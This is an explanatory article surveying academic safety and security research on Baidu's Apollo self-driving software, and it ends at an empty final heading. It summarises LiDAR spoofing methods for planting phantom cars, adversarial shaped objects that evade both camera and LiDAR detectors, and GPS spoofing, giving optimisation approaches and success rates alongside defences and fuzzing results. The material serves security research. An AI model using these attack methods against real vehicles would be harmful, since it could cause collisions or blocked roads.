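# Baidu Apollo as a test subject for research on self-driving safety and security

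## What Apollo is and why researchers test it

Apollo is an AV stack, the full set of software modules that drives an autonomous vehicle (AV), from sensing to steering. Baidu, the Chinese search company, launched it in April 2017 and has made its source code freely available since then. Baidu wrote it for carmakers and their suppliers, but university researchers also adopted it, and it became a standard target for academic work on the safety and security of self-driving software. Some researchers try to fool its sensors. Others search simulated traffic for situations in which its car crashes, or look for bugs in its code.

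### What Baidu has published

Baidu publishes Apollo's trained neural networks along with its code, so anyone can run the same obstacle detector. It also publishes recordings of real drives. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2019), for example, used sensor data that the Apollo team had collected on local roads in Sunnyvale, California.

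Apollo 1.0, released on 4 July 2017, replayed a path that a human driver had already driven, in an enclosed flat area, and could not perceive nearby obstacles, according to Baidu's *Releases* for Apollo. Version 1.5 added modules for perception, prediction and planning that September. Baidu showed 2.0, for simple city streets, at the CES electronics fair in January 2018, Just Auto reported. Version 2.5, for highways within a set area, followed on 19 April, the platform's first anniversary, according to Charice's *Baidu unveils Apollo 2.5, wins 100th partner BYD*. By the launch of 3.0 in July 2018, the code had grown from 35,000 lines to 220,000 within the year. Li Zhenyu, who ran Baidu's driving group, attributed half of the new code to safety, according to 42HOW's *After 441 days of intensive learning a more proactive and open Baidu* (2018).

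Versions 3.5 and 5.0 (Baidu skipped 4.0) extended the software to downtown and residential streets. Version 5.5, which came out in December 2019 according to CnTechPost's *Baidu Apollo gets upgrades, launches two open platforms* (2019), added curb-to-curb driving. Versions 6.0 to 9.0 mostly brought new detection models and developer tools. Baidu launched 10.0 on 4 December 2024, according to Gabriella's *Baidu launches Apollo Open Platform 10.0 to advance autonomous driving development* (2024). The newest release, 11.0, is for working vehicles such as street sweepers, delivery vehicles and campus shuttles, according to Apollo's *Release 11.0*. Baidu plans to present an "11.0 pro" and a 12.0 on 14 December 2026, according to Yicai's *Apollo开放平台新版本发布会即将召开 最新开放式自动驾驶架构将全球首发* (2026).

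*Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Pham, Yang and Yang, 2024) calls Apollo "production-grade" and places it at Level 4, the level of automation at which a car drives itself within set limits, such as a mapped area. On Apollo's *Releases* page, Baidu warns with each release from 6.0 to 9.0 that the models are for research only and that anyone who builds a product on them does so at their own risk. It gives no such warning for 10.0 or 11.0, which it presents as built for large-scale deployment. Most of the academic work concerns earlier versions, so the warning applies to it. Whether Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, runs the same code is a separate question.

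### Why academics chose it

Much academic testing used to focus on a single neural network that takes in a camera image and outputs a steering angle. Pham and colleagues argue that such networks cannot handle complex traffic and that results about them apply poorly to full AV stacks. One bad image can fool a system that relies on a single camera to decide when to brake, but if the car also has a second camera and a laser sensor, one of them will probably still detect the obstacle. Researchers therefore need the whole stack to find out whether a perception error matters.

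Pham and colleagues count only two open-source systems at Level 4, Apollo and Autoware. Autoware comes from the Autoware Foundation, an industry group, and runs on ROS, a widely used open framework for passing messages between a robot's programs. Apollo appeals to researchers particularly because of its industrial origin. Cao and colleagues chose it as their target because it has more than 100 partners and mass-production agreements with companies including Volvo and Ford. Those agreements show commercial interest in the platform, but not which parts of the open code ended up in cars.

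Researchers can also inspect Apollo's internals. Cao and colleagues studied a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the internals of the target model, and they could read those internals in Apollo. They considered this assumption realistic for other systems too, since an attacker could reverse-engineer the software. Pham and colleagues used the same openness for testing without an attacker. Apollo's modules exchange messages over named channels in Baidu's Cyber RT framework, so the team could read the list of detected obstacles with little interference. They also recorded which artificial neurons became active in the LiDAR and camera networks. This took so much computation that they had to slow the simulation to a fifth of normal speed. Otherwise, Apollo would have dropped sensor frames, causing detection errors unrelated to the test.

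Cost is another reason researchers test Apollo. Many cannot afford a car with the necessary sensors, and Apollo had a ready connection to a free simulator. Since early 2025, Baidu has also donated vehicles and test platforms to Chinese universities, including Wuhan, Zhejiang and Fudan, according to Huanqiu (2025).

### One obstacle, from laser echo to brake

Suppose a van has stopped in the lane ahead of the ego vehicle, the car driven by the software under test. A LiDAR sensor on the car's roof measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Each echo yields one point with three coordinates and a brightness value (the "intensity"), and the points from one scan form a point cloud. Cao and colleagues traced how Apollo processes the point cloud to find out whether an attacker could plant a false obstacle in it by LiDAR spoofing, which means shining laser pulses at the sensor so that it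 records points where there is no object.

The software first converts the points to a common coordinate system and compares them with a stored high-definition map. It discards points outside the road, such as those from buildings and trees, and keeps the van's points because the van is on the road. It then divides the surroundings, as seen from above, into a grid of 512 × 512 cells, out to a default range of 60 metres. If that means 60 metres in every direction, each cell is about 23 centimetres across, and the back of a van two metres wide covers eight or nine cells in a row.

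For each cell the software then computes eight numbers, or features:

- the height of the highest point in the cell, and that point's intensity
- the mean height and mean intensity of all the points in the cell
- how many points there are
- the direction and distance of the cell from the grid's origin
- whether the cell contains anything at all

The neural network receives only these numbers, a fairly crude summary of the points. Different arrangements of points within a cell can produce the same eight values, and extra points that land in an occupied cell shift its averages.

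For each cell, the network estimates the probability that the cell belongs to an obstacle ("objectness") and a confidence score for the detection ("positiveness"). It also estimates the object's height, the probability that the object is a vehicle, a pedestrian or something else, and the offset from the cell to the object's centre. The software discards cells unless their objectness is above 0.5, then uses the network's outputs to link the remaining cells into clusters. The offsets help because cells on the same object should all point to roughly the same centre. The software keeps a cluster if its average positiveness exceeds 0.1.

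Both thresholds are default settings. The second is very low, presumably because missing a real van is worse than braking for one that isn't there, but Apollo can therefore treat a cluster as an obstacle even when the network has little confidence in it.

For each surviving cluster, a "box builder" uses the original points to compute a box with a length, width and height. A tracker then matches the boxes from successive scans and adds speed, acceleration and turning rate. Without this step, Apollo could not detect that the van is standing still, because a single scan doesn't record motion.

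In Apollo 7.0, which Pham and colleagues tested with one LiDAR and two cameras, a second network called YOLO finds obstacles in the camera images. Apollo then combines the outputs of the sensors into a single list of obstacles with their positions, types and velocities, a step called sensor fusion. The sensors partly compensate for each other, because LiDAR measures distance well but does not capture colour, while cameras capture colour but measure distance poorly.

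Three more modules use the list to drive the ego vehicle. Prediction estimates where each obstacle will go next. Planning chooses the vehicle's path and speed, including whether to stop, yield or change lanes. Control converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

The grid network, which Baidu calls CNNSeg, is an early design, but it remained the default LiDAR detector until version 9.0. Baidu added a detector based on PointPillars in 6.0 and a variant of it in 7.0. PointPillars learns its own features from vertical columns of points, whereas the grid network computes them by fixed rules. The LiDAR network that Pham and colleagues describe in 7.0 still works on a grid of cells, much like the one in the 2019 account. In 9.0, Baidu replaced CNNSeg as the default with CenterPoint, which locates the centres of objects and estimates a box around each. The thresholds of 0.5 and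 0.1 therefore belong to the older detector, and a result that depends on them needs to be retested on anything from 9.0 onward. Version 10.0 added a camera-only option with two parts: one detects objects in a bird's-eye view assembled from the camera images, and the other, an occupancy network, estimates which parts of the surrounding space are filled. Baidu says this option runs at five frames a second on a single Orin, an in-car computer chip. It upgraded the design in 11.0.

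### Recorded roads and simulated ones

Researchers without a car run the stack on recorded or simulated input, and their choice limits what they can find out. The simplest tool, Sim-control, comes with Apollo. It replays recorded data and displays the stack's decisions. It has no physics engine, so the car moves exactly as planned, without skidding or brake delay. Cao and colleagues used Apollo's simulator and Baidu's recorded drives to check whether a false obstacle would change the car's driving decisions. Replay is suited to that question, but it is much less useful for judging whether a car would stop in time. Also, once the simulated car leaves the recorded path, the recording no longer matches the car's position.

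*LGSVL Simulator* (Rong, Shin and colleagues, 2020) describes LGSVL, a free simulator from an LG Electronics research lab in the United States. LGSVL uses a video-game engine to build a street in 3D and computes what cameras, LiDAR, radar and GPS would pick up there. The self-driving software receives this data and sends back driving commands, and a basic model of vehicle dynamics moves the simulated car accordingly. Researchers write each traffic scenario as a short program that specifies the road, the weather, and the positions and movements of other road users. They can repeat a scenario exactly because the physics is deterministic. A ready-made bridge translates between the simulator and Apollo's message format.

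This makes a full-stack test possible, in which an error must pass through every module and change how the vehicle moves. But LGSVL also lets researchers skip perception and give the planning module a list of perfectly accurate obstacle boxes. A crash in that mode may reveal a fault in planning but can't reveal one in the sensors or the detector, so it matters which mode a study used.

Rong and colleagues tested how closely simulated runs match reality. Working with the University of California, Berkeley, they ran thousands of generated scenarios in a digital copy of GoMentum Station, a test ground in California, and then repeated several on the real track. They concluded that simulation is effective at identifying which tests are worth running with a real car. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that a crash in the simulator would also happen on the road, and it comes from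 the simulator's own developers.

CARLA, the main alternative to LGSVL, is also open source and simulates sensors. Rong and colleagues, who developed LGSVL, wrote in 2020 that CARLA and similar simulators had grown out of machine-learning research and usually needed significant extra work to connect to a user's own stack. They were describing a competitor, but a ready-made connection is convenient for a small research group, and several teams that tested Apollo chose LGSVL.

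LG then announced that it was suspending active development of the simulator as of 1 January 2022. It said it would not fix bugs that year but promised to keep its online service running until at least 30 June 2022. According to minutes of the Autoware Foundation (2022), LG had moved its engineers to work that mattered more to its business. The simulator's source code stayed on GitHub, but the last version, 2021.3, needs the online service to download maps and vehicles and to start a simulation. LG had no plans to release the code for that service.

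Some researchers kept LGSVL in use anyway. The *SORA SVL* project set out to replace LG's online service with one that runs on a local machine. A 2024 paper by Pham and colleagues also relies on LGSVL, though they ran their experiments when Apollo 7.0 was the newest version. Researchers can also use CARLA or the local simulator that Baidu added to Apollo's visual interface in version 8.0 for debugging planning and control. It isn't clear that any of these has become the new standard. LG's instructions cover Apollo 5.0, 6.0 and the development code of the time, so groups that keep using LGSVL have a reason to keep using an old version of Apollo, which includes a detector that Baidu has since replaced.

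## Attacks on Apollo's perception with spoofed laser points and shaped objects

Researchers have fooled Apollo's detectors with laser pulses that create phantom cars and with specially shaped objects that the software overlooks. A phantom car could make Apollo brake unnecessarily, and an overlooked object could lead to a collision. Nearly all the evidence comes from recorded drives, laboratories and simulators, so it is much stronger on whether a detector can be fooled than on how a real car would then behave.

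### Why replayed laser points failed

A LiDAR spoofing device picks up a pulse from the victim's LiDAR, waits for a chosen delay and fires a laser back. A longer delay makes the false point appear farther away. The sensor that Cao and colleagues attacked fires its beams in a fixed order, so an attacker can also choose the height and direction of each point by waiting for the right beam.

Earlier researchers had produced at most ten false points in a single horizontal line. Cao and colleagues produced about 100 and could reliably place around 60 of them, all within a horizontal angle of 8 degrees. They wanted to create a phantom obstacle about five metres ahead of the car, close enough to force an immediate reaction. They produced and recorded the false points indoors, then added them to Baidu's road recordings.

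In its first attempts, the team replayed recordings from the earlier attack and from its own, moved the points to 100 different angles around the car, and tried 100 random patterns of 160 points each. Apollo detected no obstacle in any of these trials, probably because the points looked nothing like a car. A real car at that distance fills a much wider angle and can return a thousand points.

### Searching for points that score as a car

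Because this was a white-box attack, Cao and colleagues could calculate how each change to the false points affected the detector's scores. They kept a recorded group of points together and varied three numbers: its rotation around the sensor, its distance from the sensor, and a factor that stretched its height. For each setting they computed a loss, a number that falls as the attack gets closer to success. Every cell of Apollo's grid contributes

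weight × (1 − objectness × positiveness)

and the loss is the sum over all cells. The weight is largest where the attacker wants the phantom and fades with distance from that spot. Lowering the loss therefore raises the two scores that decide whether Apollo keeps a cluster as an obstacle.

Ordinary optimisation, which adjusts the three numbers step by step, succeeded in 18.9% of cases on average. The loss was bumpy at a small scale and almost flat at a large one, so small steps got stuck in the nearest dip and large steps often led the wrong way. The team then sampled many starting rotations and distances around the target and optimised from each, which raised the average success rate to 43.3% across attacks with 20, 40 and 60 points.

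The success rate of around 75% in the paper's abstract applies only to attacks with 60 spoofed points. Attacks with 20 and 40 points succeeded roughly 27% of the time on average, so an attacker whose weaker equipment could spoof only that many points would fail most of the time. The tests also used only 300 scans, all from one 30-second drive.

A real attacker could not predict the car's exact position or place the laser points perfectly. To test the effect of the car's movement, the team inserted phantoms that had already worked into the next 15 scans, about a second and a half of driving. With 60 points, the phantoms still worked in more than 75% of those scans on average. To test the effect of imprecise lasers, the team applied the same adjustments to newly recorded points and succeeded in 82% to 90% of cases. Both tests started from successful attacks, so the overall success rate under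 these conditions would be lower.

### How the road became part of a car

Apollo classified every successful phantom object as a vehicle, although the team had not aimed for any particular type. In one case, 20 false points produced an obstacle containing 283 points. The other 263 were real echoes, and the team found that such extra points came from the ground.

This could happen because the grid's summary of each cell includes the highest and mean height, but not how the points are spread between top and bottom. A few raised false points in a cell full of road echoes can therefore give the cell the height and point count of a tall, solid object. Once the network assigns the cell to an obstacle, the road echoes count as part of that obstacle too. Cao and colleagues proposed removing ground points before building the grid, or giving the network more detailed features, but tested neither.

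### From a phantom to a sudden stop

Cao and colleagues then fed their altered scans to Apollo 3.0 in Sim-control. When a phantom obstacle appeared in front of the moving car, the car slowed from 43 km/h to zero within a second, an average deceleration of about 1.2 g. Most ordinary cars cannot brake that hard on dry asphalt. Sim-control does not simulate physics, so the figure is not realistic, but the test shows that Apollo 3.0 decided to stop.

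In another test, the car was waiting at a red light, and the phantom kept it there after the light turned green. An attacker could in principle block a junction this way. Apollo can steer around a stationary obstacle, but by default it needs at least 15 metres, so a phantom a few metres ahead forces it to stop.

Cao and colleagues did not test their attack on a moving car. They acknowledged that an attacker would have to aim the laser very precisely at the LiDAR on a passing vehicle, and that only road tests could show whether this is feasible.

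### What the detectors had not learned about hidden cars

A phantom of 60 points is surprisingly sparse, since a real car five to eight metres ahead returns around 2,000, according to *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020). Sun and colleagues noted that the 2019 attack had worked only on Apollo 2.5's detector, and they looked for a more general explanation.

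Real cars sometimes return very few laser points because they are far away or mostly hidden by another vehicle, and a useful detector has to recognise these cars too. Sun and colleagues suspected that detectors had learned the sparse patterns without learning when they are physically possible.

Researchers took 100 partly hidden cars from KITTI, a public collection of recorded drives, and moved their laser points to open road just in front of the sensor. They did the same with 100 cars that were more than 30 metres away. The three detectors tested, Apollo 5.0's own, PointPillars and PointRCNN (which works on individual points), still recognised every car, and their confidence hardly changed. These scenes were physically impossible because nothing stood in front of the moved cars to hide their missing parts, and laser beams passed straight through what should have been solid metal. A single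 pattern of 38 points fooled all three detectors.

This weakness allows a black-box attack, which requires no knowledge of the model's internals. The attacker only needs the points of a partly hidden car, taken from a recording or generated by simulating laser beams on a 3D model of a car. Sun and colleagues added such patterns to about 15,000 KITTI scans, and patterns of more than 60 points fooled each detector over 80% of the time. But when they optimised 20 phantoms against Apollo 5.0 with the 2019 method, none fooled either of the other two detectors. The PointPillars result is relevant to the detectors that Baidu later based on PointPillars, but the team trained their own copy, and Baidu's may behave differently.

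The team added most of the points digitally. They produced only two of the patterns with a real laser, in the laboratory, and then inserted them into the recorded scans. Those two succeeded in about 88% of cases on Apollo 5.0, 98% on PointPillars and 75% on PointRCNN. These rates are high, but two patterns are a very small sample.

Oddly, replayed laser points, which had failed completely in 2019, worked much better on Apollo 5.0 than on the other two detectors. Sun and colleagues suggested that this happened because the bird's-eye grid loses too much information. Their improved equipment, which could place up to 200 points, may also have contributed.

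### Checking whether a car is solid

Sun and colleagues developed two defences based on the same physics. One of them, CARLO, checks each car after the detector has reported it and leaves the detector unchanged. It relies on the fact that a laser beam travels through empty air until it hits something. Beams stop at the surface of a real car, so they cross little of the box that the detector draws around it. With a phantom car, most beams pass through the box and hit the road or other objects behind it.

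CARLO divides the box into small cubes and calculates what share of them the beams have crossed. In the team's data, this share clearly separated real cars from phantoms, but the calculation took about 100 milliseconds per car, too slow for driving. CARLO therefore starts with a cruder check, which takes about five milliseconds and measures what share of the echoes from the direction of the box come from behind it. It runs the slow calculation only in doubtful cases, so the average time is 8.5 milliseconds.

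With CARLO in place, the black-box attack's average success rate across the three detectors, including Apollo 5.0, fell to about 5.5%. About 0.5% of the cars that CARLO rejected as fake were real, and all were at least 40 metres away. The team also tried to evade CARLO by making the detector draw a smaller box, but failed.

Their other defence, sequential view fusion (SVF), changes the detector itself. It first arranges the points from the sensor's viewpoint, where a hidden car appears right next to whatever hides it, while a phantom's points lie scattered among echoes from the background. A network then estimates the probability that each point belongs to a vehicle. SVF attaches that probability to the point and passes the whole cloud to an ordinary 3D detector. Processing the views in sequence seems to matter, because existing designs that combined them side by side were as easy to fool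 as before. In those designs, the 3D or bird's-eye features dominated the decision.

SVF reduced the average success rate to about 2.3%, but it made detection of real cars slightly less accurate. The team tested it only on PointPillars and PointRCNN because they could not retrain Apollo's detector. Both defences also assume that the attacker can place only a limited number of points. Sun and colleagues argued that with around 1,500 points, a phantom could become indistinguishable from a real car, and the safest response would be to brake.

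### Objects that neither sensor detects

A fake object created with a laser appears only in the LiDAR data, not in the camera image, so sensor fusion seems to be a defence as long as the attacker can't fool both sensors at once. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) challenged that assumption with adversarial objects, which are physical objects shaped so that a detection model fails to recognise them. Changing an object's shape affects the data from both sensors, whereas a sticker changes the camera image but barely affects the LiDAR data.

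The team began with a digital model of a traffic cone, bench or toy car and moved the corner points of its surface by up to two centimetres along each axis. For each new shape, they simulated the camera image and laser points, ran the detectors, and worked out which small changes would lower both detectors' scores. They repeated this with random rotations and positions so that the object would stay undetected as a car approached.

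Apollo's grid made this difficult. A laser point lies either inside a cell or outside it, so a tiny change of shape usually has no effect on the cell's features and gives the optimiser no direction for improving the shape. The team replaced the sharp boundary with a steep but smooth curve, which proved essential. Their method then succeeded with the cone in all 100 test scenes, compared with 9% for a genetic algorithm, which tries variations without needing a direction, and 8% for random dents of a similar size.

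These scenes were KITTI recordings into which the team had digitally inserted the objects, seven metres ahead of the car. They counted an attack as successful only if the camera network and the LiDAR network both missed the object. This criterion suits Apollo, which combines the two results by fixed rules, because no rule can recover an object that neither network reported. Success rates ranged from 91% to 100% for networks from Apollo 2.5 and 5.5 and for YOLO v3, which Autoware uses. Like the 2019 attack, this one was white-box.

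The team then ran three further tests, each of which was realistic in a different respect.

| Test | Object | Sensors | Apollo version | Ordinary object | Altered object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real road | Full-size 75 cm cube | LiDAR only | 2.5 (detector) | Detected in 84 of 99 scans | Missed in 107 of 108 scans |
| Laboratory | Miniature cone, scale 1:6.67 | Camera and LiDAR | 5.5 (detectors) | Detected at 19 of 20 positions | Missed at 18 of 20 positions |
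| LGSVL simulator | Virtual cone | Simulated camera and LiDAR | 5.0 (full stack) | 0 collisions in 100 runs | 100 collisions in 100 runs |

On the real road, a person drove the car while the LiDAR recorded the cube. The team later lost access to that car and built the miniature road to test a camera as well. The positions on the miniature road corresponded to distances of only 3 to 3.5 metres. By the team's figures, a car needs about seven metres to brake from 40 km/h, so the miniature test provides little evidence about detection at the distances where it matters most.

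The simulation was a full-stack test in which Apollo drove towards the cone at 30 km/h. Neither network detected the altered cone in any frame, so the car never slowed down. The attack succeeded in all 100 runs, but every run used the same cone on the same single-lane road, with only slight differences in the car's path. This shows that the attack is repeatable in one situation. The study did not test a full-size altered cone in front of a real car that was driving itself with both sensors.

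An ordinary plastic cone would do little damage to a car, but the attack becomes dangerous if someone makes the object heavy or puts a hazard behind it.

The defences in this study were much less effective than those against laser phantoms. Cao, Wang and colleagues tried four ways of filtering or compressing the sensor data. The best, a smoothing filter, still let 66% of attacks succeed when set so that the detectors could recognise ordinary cones. Retraining YOLO v3 with altered benches reduced the success rate to 69%. The team could not try this on Apollo's networks because Baidu had not released the training data. They suggested adding radar, or more cameras and LiDARs at different angles, but did not test either.

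Fusion has a similar weakness in localisation, where Apollo combines GPS with LiDAR and motion sensors to estimate the car's position. Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) found in *Drift with Devil* that 71% of even the best possible GPS spoofing attacks on a recorded drive shifted the estimate by less than 50 centimetres, too little to take the car off the road. But when the estimate became less certain, false GPS signals could outweigh the other sensors. Attacks that exploited such moments for up to two minutes produced an error large enough to take the car off the road at least 97% of the time on each of six recorded drives.

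### Newer sensors and the rest of the stack

Few researchers have tested their attacks against sensor fusion. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed attacks on the sensors of cars, ground robots and drones, and found that of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, researchers had evaluated only 4 with fusion switched on. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in another review titled *SoK*, found the same imbalance in 48 studies of attacks on perception, as well as a lack of real-world tests. They also simulated an attack that combined an infrared laser aimed at the camera with spoofed LiDAR points, and produced a phantom that both sensors registered. Fusion makes phantoms harder to create, but an attacker who can coordinate two devices may still succeed.

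Some newer LiDARs also vary the timing of their pulses at random or give each pulse a recognisable signature. Random timing undermines the 2019 attack because an attacker who can't predict the next beam can't choose where a false point will appear. A signature lets the sensor reject echoes that don't carry it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that creating a phantom within five metres of a car with a modern LiDAR and a robust detector remains difficult, since a nearby object needs many precisely placed points. Cao and colleagues had placed their phantom at roughly that distance. However, researchers have found ways to attack some of these newer sensors as well.

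Zhang and colleagues consider a moving phantom farther away more practical. The prediction module might extend the phantom's path into the ego vehicle's lane, and the planner would then brake. The attacker would have to keep the phantom moving consistently over many scans.

Apollo has features that can block attacks on prediction. It smooths each object's recorded path before predicting where the object will go, and it may make no prediction for an object that moves too slowly. Earlier researchers fooled a neural network that Apollo uses only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Otherwise, Apollo relies mainly on the lanes. Researchers who connect their own detector, tracker and predictor would overlook these features and could overestimate the danger. However, the features don't protect against a cone that the detectors miss or a stationary phantom directly in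 front of the car.

The attacks by Cao, Sun and their colleagues targeted detectors from Apollo 2.5 to 5.5. None targeted the newer CenterPoint detector, so it is unclear whether the same spoofed points and shaped objects would fool it.

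## Searching for dangerous traffic scenarios in simulation

Apollo can also fail when nobody is attacking it. Researchers look for such failures by fuzzing, which is automated testing that repeatedly alters a system's inputs and keeps the alterations that bring it closer to failure. For Apollo, a program generates a traffic scenario with other road users, runs Apollo in it, and changes their behaviour until Apollo crashes, breaks a traffic rule or gets stuck. These searches have exposed faults in Apollo, mostly in prediction and planning. They can also produce many crashes in which the other driver was at fault, which reveal nothing about Apollo.

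### The search loop

Most of the methods follow the same steps:

1. Encode a scenario as a list of values, such as each car's starting position and its speed and lane at each moment.
2. Run Apollo in the scenario and record how every vehicle moves.
3. Apply the oracle, the rule that decides whether the run counts as a failure. The simplest oracle is whether the ego vehicle hit something.
4. Score how close the run came to failure.
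5. Keep the most dangerous scenarios and alter them, for example by changing one manoeuvre at random or swapping cars between two scenarios.
6. Repeat until the time runs out, then group the failures that look alike, since a search that has found one crash tends to find many slight variations of it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the ego vehicle is driving at 15 m/s when another car cuts in 20 metres ahead at 8 m/s. The gap closes at 7 m/s, so the cars would collide after 20 / 7 ≈ 2.9 seconds if neither changed speed. Apollo brakes in time. The search then moves the cut-in to 12 metres, which leaves 12 / 7 ≈ 1.7 seconds, and keeps this variant because it is more dangerous.

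If Apollo takes one second to react, it has 13 metres left in the first version and must brake gently, at 7²/(2 × 13) ≈ 1.9 m/s². In the second version it has 5 metres left and must brake hard, at 4.9 m/s². Neither run ends in a crash, but the search uses the score to choose which one to build on.

Baidu's own security researchers have also worked on this. In *Coverage-based Scene Fuzzing for Virtual Autonomous Driving Testing*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2021) generated driving scenes automatically because there are too many possible settings for testers to choose by hand.

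### Five kinds of crash

Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *AV-FUZZER*, tested Apollo 3.5 in LGSVL on a freeway and a city road. Their score, the "safety potential", is

δ = d_safe − d_stop

where d_safe is how far the car can travel without hitting anything and d_stop is how far it travels before it stops under the hardest comfortable braking. A negative value means that the car needs more room than it has. The program measured δ four times a second and used the lowest value as the score for the whole run.

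Such a search easily gets stuck, so the team added two features. When the program found a near miss, it tested close variants for five extra rounds. When the score stopped improving, it generated 1,000 random scenarios and restarted from those least like the ones it had already tried.

One simulation took 3.6 minutes on average, so 20 hours allowed only about 330 runs. AV-Fuzzer found 13 crashes in that time, compared with 5 for a method based on reinforcement learning and 1 for random search. Li and colleagues sorted the 13 into five types:

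- A car overtakes, cuts in close and slows down. Apollo does not anticipate the cut-in and hits the car from behind.
- Apollo plans one long curve around two slow cars. The first car speeds up, but Apollo sticks to its plan, drives between two lanes and hits the second.
- A slow car drifts into Apollo's lane. In one run, Apollo estimated its speed as zero when it was moving at 4.56 m/s. In another, Apollo predicted the car's path correctly and tried to overtake anyway.
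- The car ahead hits a stationary car and stops dead. Apollo starts braking 7.3 metres away at 41 km/h, but needs at least 8.75 metres to stop.
- Apollo mistakes two cars side by side for a single car in the next lane, and keeps accelerating.

The last of these is a perception fault, which the team could find only because they ran the full stack on simulated sensor data. The first resembles an accident that the self-driving company Pony.ai reported in Fremont, California, so the weakness is not unique to Apollo. Li and colleagues report no response from Baidu.

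The team then ran the search for another 180 hours. It found 46 more crashes, all of the same five types, which the team took as a sign that the search was saturated. But AV-Fuzzer's oracle counted only collisions between vehicles. *DriveFuzz* (2022) presents a fuzzer that also checks for collisions with people and objects and for violations such as running a red light. By the paper's calculation, AV-Fuzzer would have missed 26 of the 34 bugs that this fuzzer found in tests of Autoware and CARLA's Behavior Agent, which did not include Apollo.

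### Stopping for harmless objects

A collision oracle also can't detect a car that drives too cautiously. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) present PlanFuzz, a tool for finding harmless objects that make the planner stop or give up a manoeuvre. They treat this as a security problem because somebody could place the objects deliberately to block a road, but a badly parked bicycle could have the same effect by accident.

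"Too cautious" is hard to define, because a car should stop for a box in its lane. The team therefore wrote rules for when an object is irrelevant. For instance, a box or a parked bicycle must lie completely outside the lanes the car plans to use. If all the added objects satisfy the rules and the planner still abandons its manoeuvre, the run counts as a failure. When a random alteration breaks a rule, PlanFuzz moves the object to the nearest permitted place.

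Scoring is harder here too, because the planner either stops or doesn't. PlanFuzz therefore tracks the comparisons in the planner's code that lead to a stop and measures how far each one is from changing its result.

For example, one of the flaws makes Apollo 5.0 stop permanently on a single-lane road although the lane is empty. Apollo keeps a margin of 0.4 metres from static obstacles and considers a lane blocked if the remaining space is narrower than the car, which is 2.11 metres wide by default. Two cardboard boxes just outside the lines of a 2.7-metre lane leave only 2.7 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.9 metres. As a box moves closer to the lane, the remaining space shrinks towards 2.11 metres, so the score improves well before the planner changes its decision.

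Wan and colleagues used PlanFuzz to search for planner flaws, starting from 40 drives recorded in LGSVL and giving the planner exact object positions. They found seven flaws in Apollo 3.0 and 5.0 and two in Autoware. Testing only the planner is fast. When they repeated the search from drives that had already led to a discovery, PlanFuzz found each Apollo flaw within three minutes on average, while a general-purpose fuzzer found none of them in 24 hours.

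Two more of the flaws involve ordinary road users. At a four-way stop, Apollo waits for vehicles and bicycles that arrived first, but it also waits for bicycles parked off the road within five metres of the centre of a lane, and two of these are enough to keep it there permanently. Apollo also will not change lanes if a car close behind is within 2.5 metres of the centre of the target lane. Where lanes are 3.55 metres wide or narrower, a normal car following in the middle of its own lane is close enough to block the lane change.

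Only one of the seven Apollo flaws looks like a programming mistake. Wan and colleagues attribute the other six to overcautious settings and rules, which are harder to fix because a smaller safety margin could cause collisions. They suggest a margin that varies with speed but do not develop one. They confirmed that the flaws in Apollo 5.0 were still present in 6.0, and they report no reply from Baidu in their main text.

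The team also reproduced the bicycle and lane-change failures in LGSVL with Apollo's full stack running. Their only physical test used Autoware. A person drove a car past two obstacles in a car park, and Autoware's planner, run on the recorded data, output a stop decision in every frame.

### Whose fault was the crash?

Simulated collisions can be misleading because other road users may be at fault. In *Doppelgänger Test Generation for Revealing Bugs in Autonomous Driving Software* (2023), Huai, Chen and colleagues placed one car driven by Apollo 7.0 among obstacles that moved at constant speed and ignored traffic rules and everyone else. In 240 hours, this random search produced 1,109 scenarios with collisions. The team checked them all and found that the obstacle was solely responsible every time. In 1,097 of them, it had hit Apollo's car from behind.

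DoppelTest has a separate copy of Apollo drive each car. If two cars collide, at least one copy must have made a mistake. The method needs no external simulator because a program reads each copy's position and sends it to the other copies as a detected obstacle. The search varies the routes, the starting times, the traffic lights, and the number of cars and pedestrians. It favours scenarios in which road users come close to each other, their routes cross, and the cars have to make many different decisions.

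In the same 240 hours, DoppelTest found 123 violations, of eight types, that the team judged to be Apollo's fault. The team excluded 42 collisions in which a simulated pedestrian walked into a slow car that had the right of way.

| What Apollo did wrong | Violations |
|---|---|
| Reacted too late when another road user changed direction | 41 |
| Rolled through a stop sign at about 0.2 m/s | 33 |
| Failed to plan around something moving slowly into its path | 19 |
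| Predicted another road user's path wrongly | 12 |
| Passed a stopped car in the oncoming lane and hit a vehicle on returning | 9 |
| Stopped on the line at a traffic light, then drove on at red | 5 |
| Went ahead at a junction when it should have given way | 2 |
| Failed to find a route that existed | 2 |

The red-light fault occurs because Apollo looks for traffic lights only ahead of its front end, so it ignores a light once its front has crossed the stop line. A police officer confirmed to the team that a driver would get a ticket for this. Huai and colleagues submitted a fix for one of the eight types, and Baidu accepted it into Apollo.

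DoppelTest settles the question of blame, but every driver in its simulations is as cautious as Apollo, so it cannot test how Apollo copes with reckless people. All the tests also used the same map, which covers a road in Sunnyvale with one set of traffic lights and one stop-sign junction.

Li and colleagues had used a looser standard. They held Apollo responsible if it failed to give way or keep a safe distance from the car ahead, and argued that it could have avoided the crashes by braking earlier or perceiving better. By that standard, Apollo is at fault for hitting a car that cuts in sharply, although many people would blame the other driver. Both standards are useful, because developers need to know which crashes come from a bug and passengers would expect the car to slow down when somebody is obviously about to cut in.

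Some recent work counts collisions regardless of fault. In *From Particles to Perils*, Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested Apollo 8.0 in CARLA with 20 other road users in each scenario. They counted as violations any collision with another vehicle, crossing a solid line, running a red light, and standing still for more than 15 seconds when the way was clear. Violations occurred in 18% to 30% of Apollo's runs, depending on the map and the search method. These rates are useful for comparing driving stacks, and Apollo did better than Autoware on every map. But they do not estimate how often Apollo would cause an accident, especially since the search steered the other road users towards dangerous situations.

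### Looking for close calls first

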